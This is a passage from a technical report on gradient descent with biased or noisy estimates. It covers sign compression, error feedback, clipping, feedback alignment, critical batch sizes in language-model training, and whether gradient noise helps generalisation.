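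for some fixed q > 0, together with a limit on the estimates' size. They prove that their full set of assumptions is weaker than eight earlier ones, including that of Ajalloeian and Stich.

For a purely relative bias, the two conditions differ only by a choice of learning rate. If |ḡ|² is at most Q|g|², multiplying the estimate by q/Q makes its squared bias at most (1 − q²/Q)|g|², so m is below 1.

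A round bowl in two dimensions, with loss ½(x² + y²), shows this at work. The gradient at any point is the vector from the minimum to that point. Suppose the estimate is always the gradient turned by 80 degrees. A step with learning rate η multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by

1 − 2η cos 80° + η²

This is below 1 for any η under 0.35. At the best value, 0.17, the parameters spiral inwards and their distance from the minimum shrinks by 1.5% per step, so about 450 steps reduce it by a factor of 1,000. With η = 1, which would reach the minimum in one step if the gradient were exact, the distance grows by 29% per step.

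An algorithm can fail to reach the minimum even if the inner product is positive at every point it visits. In the same bowl, let the estimate be (x, 0), so the algorithm never changes y. Starting from (1, 1), the inner product with the gradient is x², which stays positive at every step. But x shrinks towards zero, and the algorithm approaches (0, 1), where the gradient still has length 1. The cosine starts at 0.71 and tends to zero. The condition with a fixed q rules this out because it does not let the inner product shrink faster than the squared length of the gradient.

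### Keeping only the sign

Sign-based methods apply an extreme form of compression. *signSGD*, analysed by Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), computes a gradient estimate, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount against that entry's sign. When several processors train a model together, each entry then takes one bit to send instead of 32. The widely used optimiser Adam is closely related. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which gives the sign of each entry if both averages cover only the latest estimate.

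For a parameter with slope gᵢ and noise of standard deviation σᵢ, the estimate can have the wrong sign only if its error is at least |gᵢ|. Bernstein and colleagues show that the probability of this is at most σᵢ/|gᵢ|. The bound is informative only when the slope is larger than the noise, so their main theorem uses very large batches, with 10,000 examples in each batch for a run of 10,000 steps.

With small batches, the shape of the noise matters. If the noise is normally distributed and its standard deviation σᵢ is much larger than the slope gᵢ, the average sign is about 0.8 gᵢ/σᵢ. A slope one hundredth the size of the noise then gives an average sign of 0.008, which is small but in the correct direction. On average, every parameter contributes positively to the inner product with the true gradient, and the noisier ones move less. Bernstein and colleagues note that their guarantee could extend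 to small batches if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, but they leave this to future work.

Skewed noise can make sign steps go the wrong way on average. In *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) give an example in which the true slope is ¼ and each reading is 4 with probability ¼ or −1 with probability ¾. Ordinary SGD goes the right way on average because the readings average ¼, but their signs average −½, so sign steps go the wrong way on average, whatever the learning rate.

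Averaging three readings before taking the sign fixes this case, because a single 4 outweighs two −1s. The average sign becomes about +0.16. But if each processor takes the sign of its own reading and the majority decides, adding processors makes a wrong decision more likely.

Sign steps can also get stuck without any skew. In another example from the same paper, the loss is the sum of (1.5x − 0.5y)² and (−0.5x + 1.5y)², and each step uses one of the two terms at random. The two entries of either term's gradient always have opposite signs, so x + y never changes. From (1, 1), where the loss is 2, the algorithm can only reach points with x + y = 2. None of these points has a lower loss, but the minimum, at (0, 0), has a loss of zero. At (1, 1), the two possible sign steps cancel on average, although the true gradient is (2, 2).

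These examples show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, sign steps with momentum matched Adam in speed and accuracy.

### Carrying the discarded part forward

Karimireddy and colleagues fix compression bias with error feedback, an idea that practitioners had already used in speech recognition. The algorithm keeps a store of everything that compression has discarded so far, starting at zero. Each step does the following:

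1. Multiply the new gradient estimate by the learning rate and add the store.
2. Compress the result and subtract the compressed vector from the parameters.
3. Put the difference between the uncompressed and compressed vectors in the store.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) at every step, the learning rate is 1, and compression keeps only the larger entry. Without the store, the second parameter would never move. With the store, the second entry builds up from 1 to 4 over four steps, and on the fourth it exceeds the first entry's 3 and is applied in full. By then the parameters have moved by (9, 4), and the store holds the remaining (3, 0) for later steps.

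For the sign version, the compressed vector is the sign of each entry times the average absolute entry. The proof uses the point given by the parameters minus the store. This point moves exactly as in uncompressed SGD, except that the gradients are computed at the actual parameters. The distance between the two points is the size of the store. If compression always preserves at least a fraction δ of the squared length, that distance is typically at most about 2η/δ times the size of a gradient estimate. On a smooth loss, the gradient changes little over that distance, so the delay hardly matters. Compression then affects only a term that shrinks as 1/T, and the leading 1/√T term is the same as for SGD. If the loss has kinks, the gradient can change abruptly within that distance, and compression also worsens the leading term.

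Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These were the test accuracies:

| Batch size | SGD with momentum | Scaled sign steps | Sign steps with momentum | Sign steps with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 38.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% |

The collapse at batch size 8 fits the theory, since smaller batches make wrong signs more common. Error feedback reduced the training loss faster than SGD did, even though it restores the noise from a few very noisy parameters. This undermines the popular explanation, suggested by Bernstein and colleagues, that sign methods are fast because taking signs limits the influence of those parameters.

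Error feedback can recover only what compression discards. If the vector it receives is already wrong, it carries that error forward too. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), which studies training across devices that do not share their data, reports that error feedback did not always help and attributes this to wrong aggregates being carried into later steps.

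### Clipping and heavy-tailed noise

Other methods use biased estimates to reduce variance. *On Biased Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Driggs, Liang and Schönlieb, 2020) discusses SARAH, a biased method that updates its previous gradient estimate by the change in one example's gradient since the last step. To find a point with a small gradient over n examples, SARAH needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to √n, whereas the best bounds the paper lists for the unbiased methods SAGA and SVRG grow as n^(2/3). With a million examples, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants.

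The case for bias is strongest when the gradient estimates have infinite variance. Suppose the chance that an estimate is longer than u is u^(−1.5) for u ≥ 1. One estimate in a thousand is longer than 100, and one in a million is longer than 10,000. These estimates have a finite average but infinite variance, so on a parabola the expected loss after a single step is infinite, however small the learning rate.

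Clipping shrinks any estimate longer than a threshold τ to length τ and keeps its direction. If |ĝ|^α averages at most G^α for some α between 1 and 2, two bounds follow. Clipped estimates are never longer than τ, so their squared length has a finite average of at most τ^(2−α) G^α. The bias comes only from estimates longer than τ, and its length is at most G^α / τ^(α−1). A higher threshold reduces the bias but increases the variance.

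For a convex loss, with parameters that stay within a distance D of the minimum, the argument from the previous case now gives

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ½ητ^(2−α)G^α + DG^α/τ^(α−1)

The last term comes from the bias. Setting τ = G T^(1/α) and choosing the best η gives a bound of 2DG / T^(1−1/α). At α = 2 this is the usual 1/√T rate. At α = 1.5 it is T^(−1/3), so making the error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many at α = 2.

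In this analysis, the threshold rises with the length of the run. For α = 1.5 and 10,000 steps, it is about 464 G, so clipping affects only extreme estimates. Many training programs instead use one much lower threshold throughout. This is fairly safe with symmetric noise, because clipping cuts both sides equally and the bias vanishes where the gradient does. With skewed noise, it can leave a constant bias or even move the algorithm the wrong way, as in the example with readings of 4 and −1, where any threshold below 3 makes the average negative.

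In supervised learning, a finite dataset with finite gradients always has finite gradient variance. Infinite variance is still a useful idealisation when a few rare examples contribute most of the variance and most training runs of practical length rarely sample them. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses a different clipping operation, which introduces its own bias.

### Sending errors back through random weights

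These constructions all compute a gradient and then distort it, whereas feedback alignment never computes the full gradient. The standard way to compute gradients in a network with several layers is backpropagation, which sends the error at the output back layer by layer through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could do this, because a neuron would need information about the strength of connections further along the path.

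Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the backward weights with fixed random ones. In their simplest network, weights W₀ turn the input x into hidden activity h, and weights W turn h into the output. If e is the output error, backpropagation sends the hidden layer the signal Wᵀe, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. Feedback alignment sends Be, where B is random and never changes. The two signals are within 90 degrees of each other when

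eᵀWBe > 0

The angle starts at about 90 degrees, as for any two random directions in high dimension, then shrinks because W changes. Updating W₀ with the signal Be makes the hidden activity for that input more like Be. The output weights W learn from the product of e and the hidden activity, so they gain a multiple of e(Be)ᵀ. If the error has barely changed, this increases eᵀWBe by a multiple of |e|²|Be|², which is never negative.

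In the smallest possible case, each set of weights is a single number. Let the input and target both be 1, with B = 1, W₀ = 0, W = −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Following the true gradient would lower W₀, but the feedback raises it, so the error grows from 1 to 1.02 over the first few steps. Meanwhile, the positive hidden activity increases W, which becomes positive on the fifth step. From then on the feedback has the right sign, so training has made the inner-product condition hold even though it failed at the start.

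In Lillicrap and colleagues' linear network, the angle fell quickly from about 90 degrees but never reached zero, and the loss fell as fast as with backpropagation. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had a mean test error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error was still 2.4% with half of the forward and backward connections removed at random.

### Why random feedback fails on large image tasks

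Later researchers cite *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), which compared several brain-inspired methods, for the finding that feedback alignment falls behind backpropagation as tasks get harder. Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland introduced in 2016, also falls behind on harder tasks. It sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through a separate random matrix, so all layers can update at the same time.

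Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, looked for the reason in image networks with four convolutional layers. The cosine between the feedback-alignment update and the true gradient rose early in training and then stalled. Over 100 consecutive steps, the backpropagation gradients were almost perpendicular to one another and covered nearly 100 effective directions, while the feedback-alignment updates closely resembled one another and covered fewer than 20. The backpropagation gradients were the better estimates despite being less correlated with one another, because the feedback-alignment updates shared an error.

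Boeshertz and colleagues then used Muon, an optimiser that gives equal weight to every direction present in an update. Muon raised the accuracy of feedback alignment on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, from 58.3% to 69.8%. Adding random noise to the updates, which also spreads them over more directions, did not help, so the weak directions in the feedback carried useful information. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, also helped, though possibly in part for other reasons.

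A positive cosine is also poor evidence that the hidden layers are learning anything. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 network in which each block adds its output to its input. For comparison, they trained a copy with its blocks frozen at their random starting values.

| Training method | Average cosine to the true gradient | Test accuracy |
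|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | about 1 | 60.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 0.48 | 34.5% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.19 | 29.7% |
| Frozen random blocks | – | 34.9% |

Cosines of 0.48 and 0.19 correspond to angles of about 61 and 79 degrees, well below the 90-degree limit. But these are averages, and individual layers can differ widely. In a deeper version, feedback alignment had a cosine of 0.95 in the last block and 0.01 in the first. With direct feedback alignment, activity grew from about 10² to 10⁸ during training. The final normalisation step divides by the size of the activity, so the true gradient shrank to about 10⁻⁹, too small for the software to compute a meaningful cosine. The loss was still high even though the gradient was tiny, which the general nonconvex guarantee permits.

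*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy for direct feedback alignment on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%. However, the method splits each network into three modules and uses ordinary gradients inside each one.

| ImageNet network | Feedback alignment | Direct feedback alignment | Backpropagation |
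|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Boeshertz and colleagues) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.0% |
| AlexNet with Muon and batch normalisation (Boeshertz and colleagues) | 20.2% | 26.2% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-32, three modules (Lin and colleagues) | – | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, three modules (Lin and colleagues) | – | 0.7% | 73.6% |

Lin and colleagues argue that no fixed matrix can supply the correct feedback, because that feedback depends on the current activity and on later layers that keep changing. They replace each matrix with a small network that learns to predict the label from the hidden activity, and send the error back through its derivatives. This brought the feedback closer to the true gradient and raised accuracy to 61.3% on ResNet-32 and 66.3% on ViT-Tiny. When ResNet-32 was split into 16 modules and trained on CIFAR-100, the learned feedback reached 50.5% accuracy, compared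 with 15.2% for fixed random feedback and 68.0% for backpropagation.

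## How much noise language-model training tolerates

Developers train language models by backpropagation on random batches of text. The resulting gradient estimates are essentially unbiased, so they differ from the true gradient almost entirely because of noise. The squared-cosine rule predicts that returns diminish quickly once batches are larger than the noise scale N. Researchers can test this by measuring N, training with many batch sizes, and seeing where returns diminish. In recent tests on language models, that point was well above N.

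### Weighting the noise by curvature

The squared-cosine rule assumes the same curvature L in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues start from the Hessian H instead. If the parameters move by −ηĝ, the loss changes by approximately

−η (g · ĝ) + ½ η² ĝᵀHĝ

where ĝᵀHĝ is the curvature along ĝ times the squared length of ĝ. Let C be the covariance matrix of the one-example gradients, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The noise in a batch of B examples then has covariance C/B. Averaged over batches, the noise adds tr(HC)/B to the curvature term, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With axes along the Hessian's own directions, tr(HC) is the noise variance in each direction times the curvature there, added up. The expected change in the loss is

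−η |g|² + ½ η² (gᵀHg + tr(HC)/B)

As before, this is a parabola in η. At its lowest point, the expected improvement is the exact gradient's best improvement divided by 1 + N′/B, where

N′ = tr(HC) / gᵀHg

This is the curvature-weighted noise scale. If the curvature is the same in every direction, it cancels and N′ equals N, which is tr(C)/|g|². Otherwise the two differ by a simple ratio:

N′ / N = (average curvature across the noise) / (curvature along the gradient)

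The average weights each direction by its share of the noise variance.

Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction, 1 in another and 10 along the gradient, and N is 1,000. N′ is then 100 if all the noise lies in the flat direction and 10,000 if it all lies in the sharp direction. In both cases, the gradient from a batch of 1,000 has a cosine of about 0.71 with the exact gradient, but it makes 91% of the exact step's progress in the flat case and 9% in the sharp case.

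### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

As noted earlier, N can be worked out from gradient lengths at two batch sizes. Suppose eight processors each compute a gradient from 32 examples, and the program averages the eight into one gradient from 256. Over many steps, the squared length averages 5.0 for the small batches and 1.5 for the large one. Each figure is |g|² plus tr(C)/B, so

5.0 − 1.5 = tr(C) × (1/32 − 1/256)

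This gives tr(C) = 128. Subtracting 128/256 from 1.5 leaves |g|² = 1.0, so N is 128 examples. The batch gradient's cosine with the true gradient is then about 0.45 for one processor's batch and 0.82 for the combined batch.

The method becomes unreliable when N is much larger than the batch sizes. If N were 128,000 and |g|² were still 1, the two squared lengths would average 4,001 and 501. An error of 0.2% in the 501 could double the estimate of |g|² or push it below zero. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average the two quantities separately over many steps before dividing one by the other.

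N also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, N rose by the same factor, then returned to roughly its old value once they restored the settings. With smaller steps, the parameters settle closer to the bottom of the valley, where the gradient is smaller but the noise is no weaker. N is therefore meaningful only when measured at a well-tuned learning rate.

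McCandlish and colleagues estimated N′ without computing the Hessian. They took gradients from batches of different sizes, searched along each gradient for the step length that lowered the loss most, and fitted the formula to the resulting decreases in loss.

### What the 2018 experiments measured

The one-step formula also predicts how many steps and examples a whole training run needs. If training with exact gradients takes S₀ steps and N′ stays constant, a run with batch size B takes S₀(1 + N′/B) steps and uses N′S₀(1 + B/N′) examples. The minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps is N′, which is the predicted critical batch size. Training with a batch a tenth of that size takes 11 times the minimum number of steps but uses only 1.1 times the minimum number of examples.

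To test this, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and recorded the steps and examples needed to reach a given performance. The curve fitted most tasks well and gave a critical batch size that did not depend on any measurement of noise. They then compared it with N, both averaged over training:

| Task | Noise scale N | Measured critical batch size |
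|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 900 images | 200 images |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4,000 images | 500 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 images | 900 images |
| ImageNet | 30,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs house numbers | 2 images | 40 images |
| Language model (Billion Word) | 150,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Seven Atari games | 1,000–20,000 frames | 400–8,000 frames |
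| Dota 2, one against one | 300,000 frames | 3,000,000 frames |
| Dota 2, five against five | 24,000,000 frames | above 8,000,000 frames (estimate) |

The values span about six orders of magnitude, and N was usually within a factor of ten of the measured critical batch size. N was too high for image classifiers and Atari, and too low for the autoencoder and one-against-one Dota 2, a strategy game. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for this pattern. For the house-number model, which was trained with plain SGD, N′ predicted the critical batch size better than N.

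The game-playing agents used reinforcement learning, and N was roughly a thousand times larger for Dota than for Atari. McCandlish and colleagues suspect that five-against-five Dota has a larger noise scale than the one-against-one version because its situations are more varied. These figures do not measure how a bad update affects the data the agent collects afterwards.

N also grew during training. For the language model, an LSTM (a type of network that predates the transformer), N was about 1,000 tokens early on and averaged 150,000. This happens because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, while the noise stays roughly as large. Models of different sizes had about the same N at the same loss, so larger models ended with a larger N only because they reached a lower loss.

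### The critical batch size of newer language models

Aach and colleagues repeated the comparison on 433 training runs of image classifiers, GPT-style language models and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models had between 11 million and 1 billion parameters. N was again roughly the same across model sizes at equal loss, so practitioners can use a small model to estimate a suitable batch size for a large one.

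N overestimated the critical batch size for the classifiers and underestimated it for the language and diffusion models. Part of the overestimate comes from how Aach and colleagues define the critical batch size, as the point where training needs 20% more examples than with the smallest batch. The trade-off curve puts that point at about a fifth of N′, so N should overestimate it about fivefold even if N and N′ are equal. The classifiers' gap largely closed when Aach and colleagues allowed a 50% overhead. The definition makes the language-model result more striking, because if the 20% point lies above N and the curve has the predicted shape, N′ must be more than five times N.

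In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size without relying on the trade-off curve. They took checkpoints from the training of OLMo 1B and 7B, two language models with public data and weights, and continued training each one with several batch sizes. For a batch k times larger, they multiplied the learning rate by √k. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss after 2 billion tokens was within 0.01 of the loss of every smaller batch.

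By this measure, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The two models followed similar curves. N was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and for the 7B model N did not follow the same trend over training.

The size of that gap depends partly on the test. Late in training, the loss probably falls by less than 0.01 over 2 billion tokens, so a batch could pass the test while making much less progress than a smaller one. Aach and colleagues say this test comes closer to measuring the largest batch that training can use without breaking down, and they found a smaller gap in their own runs. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) cite the OLMo result when they call N a useful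 intuition rather than an exact estimator, but they do not report a new measurement of the gap.

Full training runs give stronger evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B for 608 billion tokens, then for 50 billion more while reducing the learning rate to zero. In one run, they doubled the batch size at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens, when the measured critical batch size had grown enough.

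| Batch size, in documents | Steps saved | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

The growing batch took 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss. However, the run with the smallest batch had the lowest loss on the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions. These are small differences between single runs, but they show that the batch of 4,096 performed nearly as well with a quarter as many steps.

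Besides the shrinking gradient, increasing gradient noise may also cause the critical batch size to grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in OLMo2 models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters increases with distance from the initial parameters. The parameters were moved by random perturbations rather than by training, so this is only indirect evidence of how the noise changes during training.

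Increasing the batch size also requires adjusting the learning rate. Tao and colleagues increased the batch from about 1 million to 25 million tokens while training a model with 23 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size left visible bends in the loss curve at the later increases. In repeated tuning runs, an exponent of 0.53 worked better than 0.5, which means multiplying the learning rate by about 1.44 instead of 1.41 each time the batch doubles.

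### Training on one sequence at a time

The trade-off curve sets no lower limit on the batch size. Marek and colleagues tested this with batches as small as a single sequence and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In a grid search on a 30-million-parameter model, all four optimisers they tried worked best at the smallest batch size.

Earlier experiments had found small batches unstable or inefficient. Marek and colleagues trace much of this to β₂, the Adam setting that controls how quickly old values fade from the running average of squared gradients. Each step multiplies the weight of every past value by β₂, so with the common value of 0.95 the weight halves after about 13.5 steps. That is about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of one, so the average that Adam divides by becomes very noisy.

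Their remedy is to keep the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from B to B*, β₂ becomes β₂ raised to the power B*/B. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to one therefore raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. In an earlier experiment, batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. When they repeated it with only this change, the smaller batches matched the larger ones.

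The other settings needed less adjustment. The usual value of 0.9 for β₁, which controls the running average of the gradient itself, worked at every batch size. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024 sequences, whereas the square-root rule would have raised it 32-fold. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned with weights stored in a 16-bit format to save memory, they rounded each update randomly up or down because ordinary rounding can erase very small changes.

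With one sequence per batch, even SGD without momentum matched the standard recipe for AdamW (a version of Adam) on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This comparison somewhat favours SGD, because Marek and colleagues tried four learning rates for it but took the AdamW settings from an earlier paper. On a 124-million-parameter model, where they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW, while Adam with one sequence per batch matched AdamW.

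Marek and colleagues suggest that small batches work with simple optimisers because they allow small steps, which don't overshoot the minimum in sharply curved directions. Large steps can overshoot and then bounce back and forth across the minimum, and momentum helps by averaging out these oscillations.

Batches of one sequence use the hardware poorly when many processors are available. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processors fully busy, which can be a few thousand tokens on a single device and many millions on a large cluster.

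### What the cosine leaves out

The squared-cosine rule can overestimate or underestimate progress. For the 2018 house-number classifier, the gradient from a batch of 500 images has a cosine of about 0.33 with the exact gradient, so the rule predicts 11% of the exact step's progress. But 500 was the measured critical batch size, at which the trade-off curve gives 50%. The noise did less harm than the cosine suggests, which would happen if it lay mostly in directions where the loss curves less than it does along the gradient.

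For language models, noise appears to be more harmful than the angle between the estimated and true gradients suggests. Suppose N were a hundred times smaller than the critical batch size of 4,096 documents, or about 41 documents. Batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents would then have cosines of 0.98 and 0.995, and by the rule the larger batch should make only about 3% more progress per step. Yet in the full OLMo runs, the larger batch reached almost the same loss in a quarter of the steps. The remaining noise may have limited progress even at a cosine of 0.98, which is possible if the noise lies in much sharper directions than the gradient.

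Factors other than curvature may also have contributed. Merrill and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each full run, and a poor setting could have slowed the small-batch run. Language models are also usually trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient, whereas N is defined for SGD, which uses the raw gradient. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) develops alternative noise scales for optimisers that use only the sign of each gradient component, or that, like Muon, equalise the size of an update across directions.

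Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) give more direct evidence that a few sharp directions matter in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. Partway through training a language model with Muon, they increased the batch size 16-fold and raised the learning rate by the square root of that factor. The loss was then higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, judged by an approximate Hessian. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

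Dang and colleagues use a simplified quadratic model to show why no single rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size suits every direction. The best learning rate grows roughly with the square root of the batch size in directions where curvature is low relative to the noise, and closer to proportionally with batch size where it is high. Their experiment tests the learning rate rather than N′, but it shows that about 0.001% of the directions, which the cosine gives no extra weight, can account for much of the effect of changing the batch size.

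## Training with the noise removed: does noise itself help?

So far, this report has treated noise as a hindrance that training can tolerate. Many researchers go further and claim that noisy gradients produce better networks than exact gradients would. Noise might help the optimiser reach a lower training loss by moving it away from points where the exact gradient is zero. It might also improve generalisation, which is a network's performance on examples outside its training set, even without lowering the training loss.

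Whether noise itself helps depends largely on how often training reuses its data. A network trained for hundreds of passes, or epochs, over 50,000 images can memorise them, and noise might hinder that. A language model trained on each text only once gets a fresh sample of the true objective in every batch, so it has little chance to overfit.

### Escaping saddle points

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions. For example, the loss ½(x² − y²) has a saddle at (0, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01, each exact step shrinks x by 1% and increases y by 1%. If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the parameters converge to the saddle. If a random disturbance first moves y to one millionth, the growth compounds and y reaches 1 after about 1,400 steps.

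Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, proved that SGD with a little noise added to each step gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. The proof requires every saddle to have a direction of clearly negative curvature. The added noise ensures that the steps vary in that direction, so it is unnecessary if the gradient noise already varies in every direction.

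Their bound grows at least as fast as d⁴ for d parameters, which is 10²⁴ for a million parameters. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, reduced this factor to log⁴ d, or about 36,000, ignoring constants. Their method follows exact gradients and adds one short random step when the gradient becomes small. The points from which descent would get stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random step is very unlikely to land in it.

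Exact gradient descent from a random starting point also avoids saddles eventually, but Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) proved in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that it can need exponential time, even on fairly natural functions.

Randomness therefore provably helps training escape saddles, but an occasional small random perturbation is enough. Escaping saddles also doesn't explain why noisy training often generalises better, because runs with little noise usually fit their training data well too.

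### Flat minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data. They trained each network until the loss stopped improving. All the networks reached at least 98% training accuracy, but the large-batch versions did worse on test data. They also measured sharpness, which is the largest rise in training loss when each parameter can move by up to about 0.001, expressed as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

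| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
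| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

They concluded that noise pushes the parameters out of sharp minima and lets them settle in flat ones. Flatness could help because the test loss has a slightly different shape from the training loss. If the test minimum lies 0.1 units from the training minimum, the extra test loss is 0.005 at a flat minimum with curvature 1 and 0.5 at a sharp one with curvature 100.

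A common reply, made in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), is that large-batch runs take too few steps. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the generalization gap entirely. In others, a suitable learning-rate schedule allowed ImageNet batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy.

The other objection is that flatness can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, whose product should be 1. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². That is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 10,000 at a = 100 and b = 0.01, yet both settings generalise equally well because they compute the same function. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) credits Dinh and colleagues with showing that common flatness measures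 have this defect in deep networks.

This example shows that curvature alone cannot determine generalisation, but the two could still be correlated in the networks that training finds. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) points to many applications in which reaching flatter minima improved generalisation. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples, often led to sharper minima. So did SAM, a method designed to find flat minima. These sharper minima could coincide with better generalisation.

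The evidence suggests that flatness is often a by-product of good training. Flatness can correlate with generalisation when only the batch size changes, but this correlation can disappear when the regularisation or the function being learned changes too.

### Why small batches keep curvature low

Recent work describes more precisely how batch size affects curvature. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step along the exact gradient with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, the parameters overshoot by more each time. In neural networks trained with full-batch gradients, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

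Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a counterpart for SGD. They measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient and averaged it over batches, weighting by the gradient's squared length. This average settles near 2/η. A batch's loss generally curves more along its own gradient than the full loss does in any direction, so the largest curvature of the full loss stays below 2/η, and it is lower for smaller batches.

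They distinguish this effect from ordinary jitter by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size during training. If noise alone drives the oscillations, they grow and soon settle at a larger size. If curvature drives them, the loss shoots up before training recovers.

The reduction in curvature can be small. In one experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with 2/η equal to 200, the largest curvature settled at about 208 with full-batch gradients and about 200 with batches of 100. This difference is far smaller than those Keskar and colleagues found, though they used a different measure and optimiser. The mechanism also differs from theirs, as it limits curvature throughout training rather than relying on noise to push the parameters out of a sharp minimum.

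### A penalty on gradient size

Finite learning rates have another effect, which the convergence bounds do not capture. Moving continuously down the slope for a time η leads to a point about ½η²Hg away from where a single step of −ηg lands, because the gradient changes along the way. Here g is the gradient at the starting point and H is the Hessian. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) shows that gradient descent closely follows the continuous path for a modified loss, f + (η/4)|g|². The added term has gradient ½ηHg, which over a time η shifts the path by about −½η²Hg and cancels the difference.

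Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the corresponding result for SGD. If an epoch consists of m batches with gradients g₁ to gₘ, the average run over all orders of the batches follows

f + (η/4m) (|g₁|² + … + |gₘ|²)

The extra term arises because a step on one batch changes the gradients of all later batches but not the gradient it has just used. When the dataset is much larger than the batch, the expected modified loss is

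f + (η/4) (|g|² + tr(C)/B)

where tr(C) is the variance of the one-example gradients. In terms of the noise scale N, the penalty is (η/4)|g|²(1 + N/B). With a batch a hundredth the size of N, it is 101 times as large as the full-batch penalty at the same learning rate.

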